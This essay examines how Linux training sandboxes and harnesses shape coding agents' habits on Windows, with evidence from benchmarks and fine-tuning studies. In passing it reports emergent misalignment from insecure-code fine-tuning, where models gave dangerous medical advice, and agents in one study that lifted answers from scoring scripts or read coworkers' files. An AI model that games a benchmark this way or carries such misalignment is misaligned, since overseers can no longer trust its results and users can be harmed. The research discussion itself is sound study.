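Training documents can influence what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less durable effect. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave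 worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the difference tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests with conversations and agents. If caution about files is similarly fragile, long reinforcement learning could wear it away. The toy model leaves out this possibility because it keeps w fixed.

The clearest language-model evidence on constant and varying features comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. Models fine-tuned on these examples alone also misbehave on questions unrelated to code, such as by giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers then mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90%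 of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. With the same instruction, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

In the toy model's terms, the insecure code alone kept x constant, so the bad behaviour went into θ and appeared everywhere. The mixture made x vary, and the model tied the behaviour to signs of code, which corresponds to w. Developers of commercial agents also mix sandbox tasks with ordinary conversation, but this would not necessarily confine sandbox habits to the sandbox. The sandbox tasks differ from conversation in having a shell, tools and files, and a user's machine has all of these. A deletion habit tied to them would appear on the user's computer even though it was absent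 from ordinary chat.

Accidents of the data can affect which cue a behaviour attaches to. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also used narrow fine-tuning to make models misbehave. A handful of good examples then seemed to cure them, but much of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly move the models into bad behaviour and back. An agent's caution might likewise depend on something as incidental as how a folder path looks.

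### Goblins, and training that stays put

Evidence from commercial models is mixed on how widely a trained behaviour spreads. The best-documented case of a behaviour spreading widely is the goblin habit that OpenAI traced to its "Nerdy" reward. The company noticed the habit after launching GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward had been scoring answers with these words above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language without mentioning goblins, and creature metaphors happened to score well.

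The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses did. Mentions could still have risen by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, because the same proportional rise from a much lower base adds few mentions.

The toy model would have predicted less spread than OpenAI saw. If x = 1 now stands for the Nerdy prompt, and the reward is applied only there, each update adds equally to θ and w. A rare word that became three times as common without the prompt should then have become about nine times as common with it. The nearly equal rises that OpenAI saw would mean that almost all the change went into the part of the model that both conditions share. This would be unfavourable for a habit learned in a sandbox, because the habit would increase nearly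 as much outside the sandbox as inside it.

OpenAI also describes a second way a verbal habit can pass from one model to the next, which is that developers reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. The company found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress them. A deletion habit could spread the same way. Developers usually filter out failed attempts, but an attempt that deleted a folder without looking inside it and then passed its tests would stay in the examples.

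By contrast, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI investigated the goblin habit because it had spread, and would probably never have looked into a verbal habit that stayed under one prompt. But developers deliberately check whether alignment training has spread, so they also find cases where it hasn't.

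Competing rewards may also explain some of the difference. Little in the rest of training penalised a stray goblin, whereas an agent trained to be careful in conversation may then spend thousands of rollouts in sandboxes where being careful lowers its reward. In the toy model, caution training that lowered θ to −2 would cut unseen deletion to 12%. Further sandbox training at the same step size would return it to 50% in about 28 updates.

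## Linux commands on Windows machines

An agent that runs a Linux command on Windows usually gets an error message, so researchers can count these mistakes more easily than they can count folders deleted without inspection. They can also test the same model on both systems. But an agent may use Linux syntax out of habit or because it doesn't know the Windows command, and most published figures don't separate these two causes.

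### Where bash and PowerShell differ

The table compares bash with Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows. The last column shows what happens when an agent uses Linux conventions.

| Task | Linux with bash | Windows PowerShell 5.1 | Result of using the Linux way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a second command only if the first succeeds | `&&` | An `if` statement that checks the first result | An error, and neither command runs |
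| Put a quotation mark inside double-quoted text | Backslash before it | Backtick before it | An error or altered text |
| Write a file path | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | `C:\Users\ana\notes.txt` | Forward slashes often work, but Linux locations don't exist |
| Save output to a file with `>` | Usually UTF-8 text | UTF-16 text | No error until another program misreads the file |
| Delete a file that a program has open | Normally works | Often fails | An error |
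| Start a program in the background | `&` at the end of the line | `Start-Process` or `Start-Job` | An error |

The semicolon is the obvious substitute for && because it separates commands in both shells, but it runs the second command even if the first one failed. If an agent rewrites `cd build && rm *` as `cd build; rm *` and there is no build folder, the second command deletes the files in the agent's current folder.

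Quoting is harder to get right because the two systems pass arguments to programs differently. A Linux shell splits the line into arguments and passes the program a list, while Windows passes a single string that the program has to split. PowerShell 5.1 also drops some inner quotation marks, so a program that should receive `{"id":7}` may receive `{id:7}`. The program then reports an error about invalid data, and the agent may spend several turns looking for the fault in the wrong place.

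Commands can fail because Windows and Linux handle file paths differently. Bash treats a backslash as an escape character, so an unquoted Windows path loses its separators when typed into bash on Windows. Linux commands often discard unwanted output by sending it to `/dev/null`, but PowerShell treats this as an ordinary file in a folder that doesn't exist. Windows normally treats `Readme` and `README` as the same file name, while Linux treats them as different names.

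Linux lets a program delete a file that another program is using, and the data remain until the last program closes it. On Windows, the program that opened the file can lock it against deletion. An agent rebuilding an application may therefore have to stop the running copy first, a step it could often skip in a Linux sandbox. The Linux command `kill` normally sends a program a signal to close, which gives it a chance to save its work, whereas PowerShell's `kill` ends the program at once.

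PowerShell also accepts `ls`, `cat`, `cd` and `rm` as names for its own commands, but not with their usual Linux options. For example, `rm notes.txt` works but `rm -rf build` fails. So an agent with a strong habit of using bash can work on Windows for several turns before anything goes wrong.

### What happened to the double ampersand

In the deployment session that Tang and colleagues reproduce, the agent's first line was meant to enter the project folder and, if that worked, show the state of the repository. PowerShell 5.1 checks a whole line before running any of it, and it rejected this one, so neither command ran.

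The agent fixed the problem only after the developer pasted the error message into the chat. In a training sandbox, the harness would have returned the error directly to the agent, which could probably have fixed the line without help. The session log doesn't show why the developer had to relay the message.

The agent was also not quite right when it said that PowerShell does not support &&. Version 5.1 does not, but PowerShell 7 has accepted the operator since 2020, and the error message included the words "in this version". The agent knew how to repair the command, but its knowledge of PowerShell was a little out of date. In PowerShell 7, the same line would have worked and nobody would have noticed the habit.

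### How often developers complain about such commands

The study behind this example, published in May 2026, used session logs from two sources. Developers had exported 14,789 of the sessions with a tool called SpecStory and stored them in public repositories. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a dataset of command-line sessions that developers agreed to share.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every breakdown that the developer had objected to, with quotations from the log. This produced 29,896 records. The same model then checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 records. The most common reason for rejecting a record was that the agent might have done the supposedly missing action outside the visible log.

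Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the system captured the episodes in 30 sessions, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2. On a separate set of 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, found 362 valid episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340, so the counts don't seem to depend much on which model reads the sessions.

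Commands and tool calls that were malformed or aimed at the wrong target made up 2.87% of episodes (2.09% in code editors and 4.32% in command-line sessions). This was the least common of the seven kinds of breakdown, at about 460 episodes, or one for every 44 sessions. That number is too high for Linux commands on Windows alone, because the category also includes wrong port numbers, incorrect paths and tests run against the wrong target. But it also leaves out commands that agents corrected before anyone complained, as they are likely to do when they see an error message.

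Two further results fit the idea that agents can usually repair these mistakes but don't stop making them. Among malformed-command episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in about a fifth, compared with 3% for breakdowns of all kinds. Tang and colleagues also looked at consecutive troubled sessions in the same repository. If one session had a malformed command, the next was 4.1 times as likely as usual to have one too, the strongest persistence of any category. A habit could explain this pattern if the agent started each session afresh on the same Windows machine, but so could an unusual project set-up that the agent never learned to handle.

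The study's small category for habits, "default-driven override", includes a case in which an agent kept adding edge-case checks to a script its developer wanted minimal. The category is a poor measure of habits learned in a sandbox because it requires the agent to go against a preference the developer specifically stated, and few people think to tell an agent which shell they have. The study also instructed its labelling model to choose "cannot determine" rather than speculate about an agent's training. A habit that nobody had forbidden could therefore be labelled with another cause or none.

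Even under these definitions, the cause labels are among the least reliable in the study. On 100 records that experts had labelled, the model's cause labels matched the experts' 72% of the time, compared with 96% for its labels of whether the episode was resolved. The logs are evidence that bad commands are a small share of what developers complain about, but they aren't enough to tell how much of that share comes from habit and how much from inability.

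### Scores on Windows repairs

Benchmarks avoid the problem of silent corrections because they give every agent the same tasks and check the results with tests. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe an agent they developed to prepare code repositories for testing. They used it to turn real bug reports into tasks for a Windows benchmark called SWE-bench-Live/Windows.

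The 60 Windows tasks came from 500 reports from 2025 that a language model had classified as specific to Windows. The rest were dropped because the report was unclear, the repository would not build, or no test could confirm the fix. Another 612 tasks, in six programming languages, are for Linux.

The three agent harnesses in the Linux tests, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code, did not run in Windows containers. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a simple one, Win-agent, with the same tools as SWE-agent and OpenHands. The closest comparison is between Win-agent and SWE-agent:

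| Model | Linux tasks solved, SWE-agent | Windows tasks solved, Win-agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 28.4% | 30.0% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus | 22.7% | 20.0% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% | −13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | −13.3 |

Claude scored slightly higher on Windows than with any of the three Linux harnesses, according to the paper's tables, although its text states that every model's success rate fell on Windows and that Claude remained robust. With only 60 tasks, chance alone would typically shift a score by about six points, so Claude's small gain and the exact order of the other models mean little. The lower scores of the other five models are more informative, but the Windows tasks also differed from the Linux ones.

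The appendix helps explain the lower scores. The researchers read 100 failed attempts, listed the types of failure, and had GPT-5.2 classify all the failed attempts. On both systems, agents had the most trouble finding the right place in the code to edit. On Windows, agents more often failed to run the program or to reproduce the reported bug. Errors in the repair itself made up a smaller share. Once the agent had found the right place, many Windows repairs were simple, such as changing a path from the Linux format or replacing a bash command with its PowerShell equivalent.

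If the Windows repairs were easier to write, the gap in scores understates how much trouble the agents had in operating the machine. That trouble need not come from a bash habit. An agent may fail to run a program because it doesn't know which Windows compiler the project needs, and changing the shell syntax wouldn't help. The classification has no separate type for commands written for the wrong shell, and the model's labels could differ from the researchers' own by as much as 20%.

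Very few Windows attempts reached the limit of 100 steps. A habit that wastes one turn each time, like using the double ampersand, would mostly cause failures by using up steps, so such habits can't explain many of the failures.

### Moving code between systems

*OS-Bench*, released in October 2026, tests agents on moving code between Windows and Linux. Of its 140 tasks, drawn from 111 repositories, 91 move code to Linux and 49 to Windows. Agents work on these operating systems and also have to write code that handles the differences between them.

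The researchers started with projects that already supported both Linux and Windows. They ran each project's tests on both systems and recorded which lines of code ran on only one. A language model and then people picked out the lines whose purpose depended on the operating system. Another model removed those lines for one of the systems and left harmless-looking placeholders, so that no obvious error would lead the agent to the gap. The average task involved 271 such lines in seven files. The agent had to restore the missing behaviour, and its solution counted only if the project's tests passed on the target system and the project still worked on the original one.

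The best result towards Linux was 26.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands, and the best towards Windows was 20.4%, by GPT-5.6-Sol in Win-agent. There are several reasons not to attribute this six-point gap to training on Linux.

The two figures come from 24 successes in 91 tasks and 10 in 49. The gap between them has a standard error of about seven points, which is larger than the gap itself. Go projects, which agents found hard in both directions, also made up 37% of the Windows tasks and 22% of the Linux ones. Weighting the languages as in the Windows set would lower Claude's 26.4% to about 25.5%, so the language mix explains roughly one point of the gap. No task appeared in both directions, so nobody knows whether the individual Windows tasks were harder.

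The harness has a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 of the Linux tasks with SWE-agent and 21 with OpenHands, a difference of 12 percentage points on the same operating system. OpenHands has a dedicated planning tool, which Win-agent lacks. With SWE-agent, whose tools match Win-agent's, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 18.7% of the Linux tasks, compared with 20.4% on Windows.

The scoring rule can reverse the comparison again. If a solution only has to work on the target system, the same model in the same pair of harnesses solved 47.3% of the Linux tasks and 26.5% of the Windows tasks. Across all six models, with the matched tools, the figures are 38% and 17%. Agents were evidently much less successful at getting code to work on Windows in this benchmark, which the headline gap of six points does not show.

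The agents could not see the original system while they worked, but their solutions were also checked there. With SWE-agent, 112 of the 210 solutions that worked on Linux had no confirmed pass on Windows, and 22 of the 49 that worked on Windows had no confirmed pass on Linux. Agents therefore lost about half of their apparent successes in either direction. Thinking in Linux terms probably doesn't explain this alone, since the agents working on Windows were not much better at keeping the Linux version intact.

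Another reason *OS-Bench* can't measure the habit of typing bash is that Win-agent's instructions tell the model it is in Windows PowerShell. They also include a warning against one PowerShell command that would end the session. The tasks therefore don't show which shell the model would have assumed by default. An agent could still type bash commands after such a reminder, and the recorded attempts would show how often it did, but the published scores only show whether the finished code worked.

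On Windows, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 15 of 16 tasks with text encoding differences and 26 of 32 with file path differences. But most tasks belonged to several categories, and the model also failed about three-quarters of the tasks that involved operating system calls. The figures therefore don't show that encoding or paths made the tasks difficult.

### OpenAI's Windows training

The argument about sandboxes assumes that private training resembles public training. For Windows, OpenAI has directly addressed how it trained its own models. In November 2025, its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* described that coding model as "the first model we have trained to operate in Windows environments". By this account, Windows users had access to OpenAI's earlier coding agents even though those agents had not been trained to operate in Windows.

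The sentence omits how much of the training took place on Windows and whether the model practised in PowerShell by reinforcement learning or copied examples. The earlier models also had some knowledge of Windows, because their pretraining data included text about it. Still, the statement confirms that one major developer's training machines differed from users' machines until late 2025, and it makes later OpenAI models a worse example of agents trained only on Linux.

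A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) called the next version "much more effective and reliable" at coding in native Windows environments. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) also reported improved performance on Windows. Neither statement included a figure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) claimed that the following model was better than GPT‑5.2‑Codex at coding in general. That improvement could extend to Windows, but the general claim doesn't show that it does.

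OpenAI's products have moved towards the user's own shell. Its Codex app for Windows works with PowerShell without needing a Linux layer or a virtual machine, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI releases a Windows version of Codex coding app*. OpenAI built what it calls a Windows-native sandbox for the app. Here "sandbox" means a set of restrictions on what the agent can access on the user's computer, not an environment it trains in.

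OpenAI now recommends this native mode by default, though users can still run the agent in Linux inside Windows, which some developers prefer. The recommendation makes skill in PowerShell more important.

To measure the effect of its Windows training, OpenAI would have to run the models from before and after that training on the same Windows tasks. Its November announcement compares GPT-5.1-Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on three general coding benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the score rose from 52.8% to 58.1%. None of these benchmarks tests performance on Windows. The newer model also ran at a higher reasoning setting, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of training even on Linux.

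SWE-bench-Live/Windows offers a rough substitute, with results for two OpenAI models that both came after the change. GPT-5.2 solved 20.0% of its Windows tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 26.7%. On Linux with SWE-agent, the score rose from 26.0% to 40.0% between the same two models. Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from 20.0% to 21.7% on Windows and from 22.7% to 34.8% on Linux. Both companies' models improved less on Windows than on Linux, though OpenAI's gained more on Windows than DeepSeek's did.

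That would fit a modest benefit from Windows training, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI's gain is four tasks out of 60. The Java percentages also suggest that the newer models were tested on more Linux tasks than the older ones (102 in Java instead of 62), so part of the rise on Linux may reflect different tasks. The rankings also conflict, since Claude led on SWE-bench-Live/Windows while an OpenAI model led by two tasks on the Windows half of *OS-Bench*.

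### How much is habit and how much inability

Many of the wrong first commands probably come from habit. The agent in the deployment session wrote the line correctly as soon as it saw the error. Such mistakes do little harm when they produce an error. They make up at most a few percent of developers' recorded complaints, although agents surely make more of them than developers report.

The lost benchmark points look more like inability. Agents on Windows had trouble running programs and reproducing bugs, they rarely ran out of steps, and in *OS-Bench* they already knew which shell they were in. The agent that Li and colleagues built to prepare repositories also shows a lack of knowledge. On Windows it succeeded with 60.5% of 200 repositories with web search and 51.5% without it. Searching shouldn't make much difference to an agent that knows what to do and only tries the wrong command first.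 But the agent also lost seven points without web search on Linux, nearly as many as the nine it lost on Windows, so it had gaps in its knowledge on both systems.

Under this division, a habit can be misclassified as an inability, because an agent that fails to run a program may have tried only the ways that work on Linux. Final scores can't distinguish the two, but counting bash syntax in the recorded Windows attempts and checking how often the agent recovered from it would settle much of the question.

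The sandbox can also leave an agent unable to do a task. An agent that has practised thousands of tasks on Linux and none on Windows has had no chance to learn how Windows programs install, lock files or fail, even if it has no preference for bash. On present evidence, this lack of practice probably leaves more of users' tasks unfinished than the habit of typing Linux commands does. The habit is the bigger problem when a command succeeds but does the wrong thing, such as one with a semicolon in place of a double ampersand, because neither the agent nor the user sees an error.

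## Typed commands, graphical programs and familiar tools

Many agents can use a Windows desktop without a shell, by looking at a screenshot and responding with a mouse click or a keypress. An agent that trained without a display has practised only typed commands, so it might keep typing them where clicking would suit the user better. But it might also type commands because they work better, and on many tasks its behaviour would look the same either way.

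### One number, two routes

Suppose a user has her household budget open in a spreadsheet program and asks the agent to change March's rent from 1,200 to 1,350. She added three rows this morning and hasn't saved them.

An agent that uses commands finds the file and runs a short Python script, which reads the file from the disk, puts 1,350 in the right cell and saves. This takes a second or two, and the script can print the new value as a check. But the saved file lacks the user's three unsaved rows, and the open window still shows 1,200. If she saves, her version overwrites the agent's, and if she reloads the file, she loses her rows. On Windows, Excel normally locks a file it has open, so the script would fail with an error. LibreOffice on Linux only leaves a marker file, which doesn't stop a Python script from saving.

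The script also returns only what the agent asks for. If the user colours a cell yellow once her accountant has approved it, an agent that reads only the cell's value will miss the approval. The totals may be out of date too, because openpyxl, a common Python library for spreadsheets, doesn't recalculate formulas.

An agent that works from screenshots estimates where the cell is, clicks on it, types the number and takes another screenshot to check. It can see the unsaved rows, the yellow cell and the new total. The user can watch the pointer move and stop the agent. But the agent may click one row too low, or miss a second copy of the figure on another sheet. If the user is typing at the same time, her keystrokes mix with the agent's. When the agent saves, it also saves her three rows, which she may only have been trying out.

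*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, describes the trade-off in similar terms. Screenshots let an agent use programs it could not otherwise operate, and they show colour-coded warnings and disabled buttons. But the agent has to interpret images, gets less definite feedback and needs more computing power. The survey estimates that 60–80% of enterprise workflows run only through graphical interfaces, but its source dates from 2018.

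### Training a choice between clicking and code

In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (October 2026) trained an agent to use both the graphical interface and code. At every step, the model receives the user's request, its own history and a screenshot. It can then click, type, scroll, run Python or bash code, or declare the task finished. If it runs code, it reads the output before the next step.

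The practice machines were Ubuntu virtual machines with a desktop and 44 ordinary applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored each desktop and proposed a task, then wrote a program in a separate session to check the result. The program checks the final state, usually a file, so an agent gets the same score for the same outcome whether it clicks or writes code. Claude then demonstrated the tasks using both methods. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 31,000 samples from successful demonstrations and 40,000 general samples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on more than 100 Ubuntu machines.

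Giving Qwen3.5-27B a code tool didn't help by itself on OSWorld, a benchmark of Ubuntu desktop tasks. The model solved 46.6% of 361 tasks by clicking alone and 46.5% when it could also run code. After training on the demonstrations, from which it learned when to use code, it solved 62.75%. When the researchers switched code off in the same trained model, its score fell by more than ten points, to 52.1%.

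In another comparison, they trained two copies of the base model on 10,000 samples each. One copy's samples contained only clicking, and the other's contained both clicking and code. Both copies could use code in the test. The first used code for 11.7% of its actions and the second for 37.1%, but the second's success rate was only three percentage points higher. The demonstrations therefore affected how often the agent used code much more than how well it did. Both copies learned by imitation, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning in a sandbox has the same effect.

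Reinforcement learning did shift the balance, for an unexpected reason. With a standard algorithm called GSPO, a relative of PPO, the share of actions that ran code rose from 27.9% to 40.0%, while success fell slightly, from 62.75% to 60.47%. GSPO computes one ratio r for a whole training sample by averaging over all its tokens, the word fragments a model produces:

log r = Σ (n_k / N) · d_k

Here n_k is the number of tokens in step k, N is the total, and d_k is the average change in the log-probability of that step's tokens. Scripts are much longer than clicks, so they get more weight. In a sample with four 50-token clicks and one 600-token script, the script gets 75% of the weight. Yang and colleagues replaced n_k / N with 1/K, where K is the number of steps, which would give the script 20%. With the same starting model, data and reward, the share of code then stayed near its original level,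 at 26.1%, and success rose to 66.44%.

The tendency to default to code had grown without earning more reward, unlike the leftover-folder habit in the toy model. The evidence is one run of each algorithm and a mathematical account of why length matters, which the researchers treat as only part of the explanation. Still, it suggests that an agent can drift towards commands even in a sandbox with a screen and a mouse.

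Agents that switch between clicking and code can also run into the problem in the spreadsheet example. In one failed attempt, the agent correctly made the first of two changes to a presentation by clicking, but didn't save it. It then made the second change with code, which edited and saved the older copy on the disk. Back in the open program, it chose "Don't Save" and lost the first change. In another attempt, the agent used code to move a table from a spreadsheet to a document and lost the shading on alternate rows. It saw on the screen that something was wrong, but decided that dollar signs were missing and added those.

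Looking at the screen also helped agents catch mistakes. One agent made a chart with code, saw in the window that a data series was missing, and fixed it. In 22 of the 30 attempts at multi-application tasks that the researchers read, the agent used typed commands to check or repair work done in graphical programs, or the reverse. The researchers chose the 30 attempts as representative examples, so the proportion may not hold more widely.

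### Windows scores without Windows practice

Yang and colleagues also tested their agent on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of about 150 tasks on Windows 11. They had trained it without any Windows data.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Ubuntu tasks solved (OSWorld) | Windows tasks solved (WindowsAgentArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking only, no added training | 46.61% | 40.82% |
| Clicking and code, no added training | 46.50% | 56.41% |
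| Clicking and code, after demonstrations | 62.75% | 57.95% |
| Clicking and code, after reinforcement learning | 66.44% | 63.87% |

These results count against a strong claim of imprinting, by which an agent that practises on Ubuntu becomes so attached to Ubuntu's ways that it does worse on Windows. The demonstrations and the reinforcement learning both took place entirely on Ubuntu, and the Windows score rose after each. The largest jump, of nearly 16 points, came from giving a code tool to a model that had gone through none of this training. On these tasks, then, code worked better than clicking alone, and an agent that chose it would not need a habit to explain the choice. (Qwen3.5's developers had trained it before release, perhaps partly in terminals, so the model wasn't free of earlier practice.)

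The results in *OS-Helix* don't show that training on Ubuntu transfers well to Windows. The demonstrations added 16.25 points on Ubuntu but only 1.54 on Windows. The Windows gain amounts to about two tasks and could easily be chance. One reason it was small may be that the untrained model already used code well on Windows and had less room to improve. The paper reports a total improvement of 23.05 points on Windows, but about two-thirds of that comes from access to the code tool.

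The scores for office programs are less encouraging. On Ubuntu, training on the demonstrations raised success in LibreOffice from 39% to 73%. On Windows, success in two of the same LibreOffice programs was 41.9% before the training and 39.5% after it, and it was still 39.5% after reinforcement learning. The tasks differ between the benchmarks, but one might have expected some of the large gain on Ubuntu to carry over to Windows.

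The instructions also made Linux habits less likely to appear by telling the model that it was on Windows 11, that bash was unavailable and that it had to write Python, from which it could call PowerShell. Even so, Yang and colleagues found in the failed attempts that the agent often had the right plan but mixed bash-like patterns into its commands. They give no count, and they attribute the mistakes to the lack of Windows commands in the training data. These findings still support the weaker claim that practice on Linux affects how an agent writes commands, even when it is told not to use bash.

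### The case for the shell

The strongest evidence that agents do well to prefer a shell comes from a study of office work, *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, September 2026). It compared bash with typed tools rather than with clicking. Typed tools are functions with fixed names and inputs, such as one that sends a chat message or one that reads a PDF.

In the experiment, two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, received the same tasks and basic instructions under five arrangements: typed tools alone, bash alone, both together, bash with a folder where the agent could keep tools it had written, and programmatic tool calling. In the last arrangement, the model writes a Python program that can combine the typed tools in loops and sequences but can't do anything else.

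The tasks came from two benchmarks. The researchers used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company and the agent's coworkers. The 480 tasks in APEX-Agents cover investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The scores include credit for partly finished work.

| Tools available | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
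|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that call typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash and saved tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

Bash beat typed tools in all four comparisons and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. For Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, the average cost of a task fell from $1.20 with typed tools to $0.37 with bash. Adding typed tools to bash did not detectably change the scores.

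Bash's better performance is harder to explain. A program that calls typed tools can combine many operations in one step, as a shell can, yet this arrangement scored far below bash. One remaining explanation is that the typed tools gave agents less access. TheAgentCompany came without typed tools, so the researchers built 60, which didn't cover everything a shell could access. On APEX-Agents, where the tools came with the benchmark, bash's advantage was only five to seven points. The gap was widest in software engineering and narrowest in corporate law.

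The other explanation is familiarity. Mak and colleagues observe that developers train leading models to use bash, so the comparison may partly reflect the models' practice with it. Separating the two explanations would require training a model equally on both kinds of tools.

The agents also found shortcuts through the shell during development. Some took answers from the benchmark's public scoring scripts or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking them questions. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. Any they missed would have inflated the advantage of bash.

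When agents had both bash and typed tools, they typically used the shell for less than half of their calls. On TheAgentCompany, they made about six shell calls per task out of 13 or 14 in all, and on APEX-Agents about three out of 11 or 12. Opus 4.8 would have done slightly better, and at lower cost, with the shell alone. If these models have a habit of using bash, it is weak enough that listing other tools changes their behaviour.

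The two models differed more in how they used the shell. On APEX-Agents, with bash as the only tool, Opus 4.8 used && or || in 48.6% of its shell calls, while GPT-5.5 used them in 11.6%. GPT-5.5 usually wrote a longer program directly into the command instead. The tasks and tools were the same, so the difference must come from the models, though not necessarily from the sandboxes they were trained in. On TheAgentCompany, both models used these operators in about half of their shell calls, so the preference also depends on the work.

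### Tools a model already knows

Cursor's December 2025 account of adapting its code editor to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that a model can be slow to use unfamiliar tools. When the model struggled with an edit, it sometimes wrote the file with a short Python script instead of using the editing tool. It also rarely called a tool that lists possible errors in the code until Cursor added a few sentences of instruction on exactly when to call it. The instructions made a significant difference, so the model was able to use the tool but didn't do so by default.

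Cursor gives no success rates from before and after these changes. It reports only one large effect, which involves the notes a reasoning model writes between tool calls. When the harness failed to pass these notes back to GPT-5-Codex, performance on Cursor's internal tests fell by 30%. OpenAI measured a 3% drop for the general model GPT-5 on a different benchmark. This suggests that the coding model relied more on its harness to preserve the notes, though the different tests may account for some of the gap. Cursor sells the harness, so it has a reason to present such adjustments as valuable.

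In published experiments, models lose the most performance when the harness can't read their output. Thangarajah and colleagues tested SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, a model fine-tuned for repairing code, in a harness called OpenCode. It solved 8.4% of the tasks, compared with 18.4% for its base model, because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. In mini-swe-agent, a much simpler harness that accepts only bash, it solved 37.6%, compared with 8.0% for its base model. The model had evidently kept its programming skill, and translating its tool calls into a format OpenCode could read might have recovered most of the loss.

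Practice with an editing format also seems to matter. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) removed one kind of file edit from the training examples, in which the agent names a piece of text and its replacement. The model trained without these edits solved far fewer of a set of easier bug-fixing tasks. This doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the model also lost practice in editing files.

### Moving a trained model to another harness

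*CoTrace* (2026) is a more direct test. It alternated between improving a harness and training Qwen3.5-9B to work in it, once by having the model copy examples and once by reinforcement learning. It then ran the trained models on the 300 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Lite, first in mini-swe-agent and then in the final version of each model's own harness.

| Model | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in its own harness | Difference in points |
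|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.7% | 37.3% | +2.6 |
| After copying examples | 24.7% | 35.0% | +10.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% | +4.3 |

The base model had not trained in either harness, so its gain of 2.6 points shows roughly how much better the improved harness was in itself. The model that had copied examples gained 7.7 points more than the base model, probably because it was familiar with the harness. It ended 155 of the 300 attempts in mini-swe-agent without submitting any change to the code, compared with 64 in its own harness.

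The model trained by reinforcement learning had an extra gain of only 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and beat the base model in both harnesses. This result comes from a single small model, but it gives some reason to think that fine-tuning on recorded attempts ties a model to its harness more closely than reinforcement learning does. Habits that appear after such fine-tuning may therefore be stronger than those that reinforcement learning in a sandbox produces.

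Neither model's training helped much on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, when the researchers used their original harness. Over three trials, the base model solved an average of 18.7 tasks and the model trained to copy examples solved 18.3, while reinforcement learning added about one task. Training had added six and seven tasks out of 102 on the benchmark used to develop the models. But the tasks changed as well as the harness, so the difference may have little to do with familiar tools.

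A smaller change of harness had no measurable effect. In *CoTrace*, one round of training raised the number of solved tasks by four, both in the harness the model had trained with and in the version that replaced it. Thangarajah and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts from one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The trained model solved 52.8% of tasks in that version and 54.6% in a later one with updated tools.

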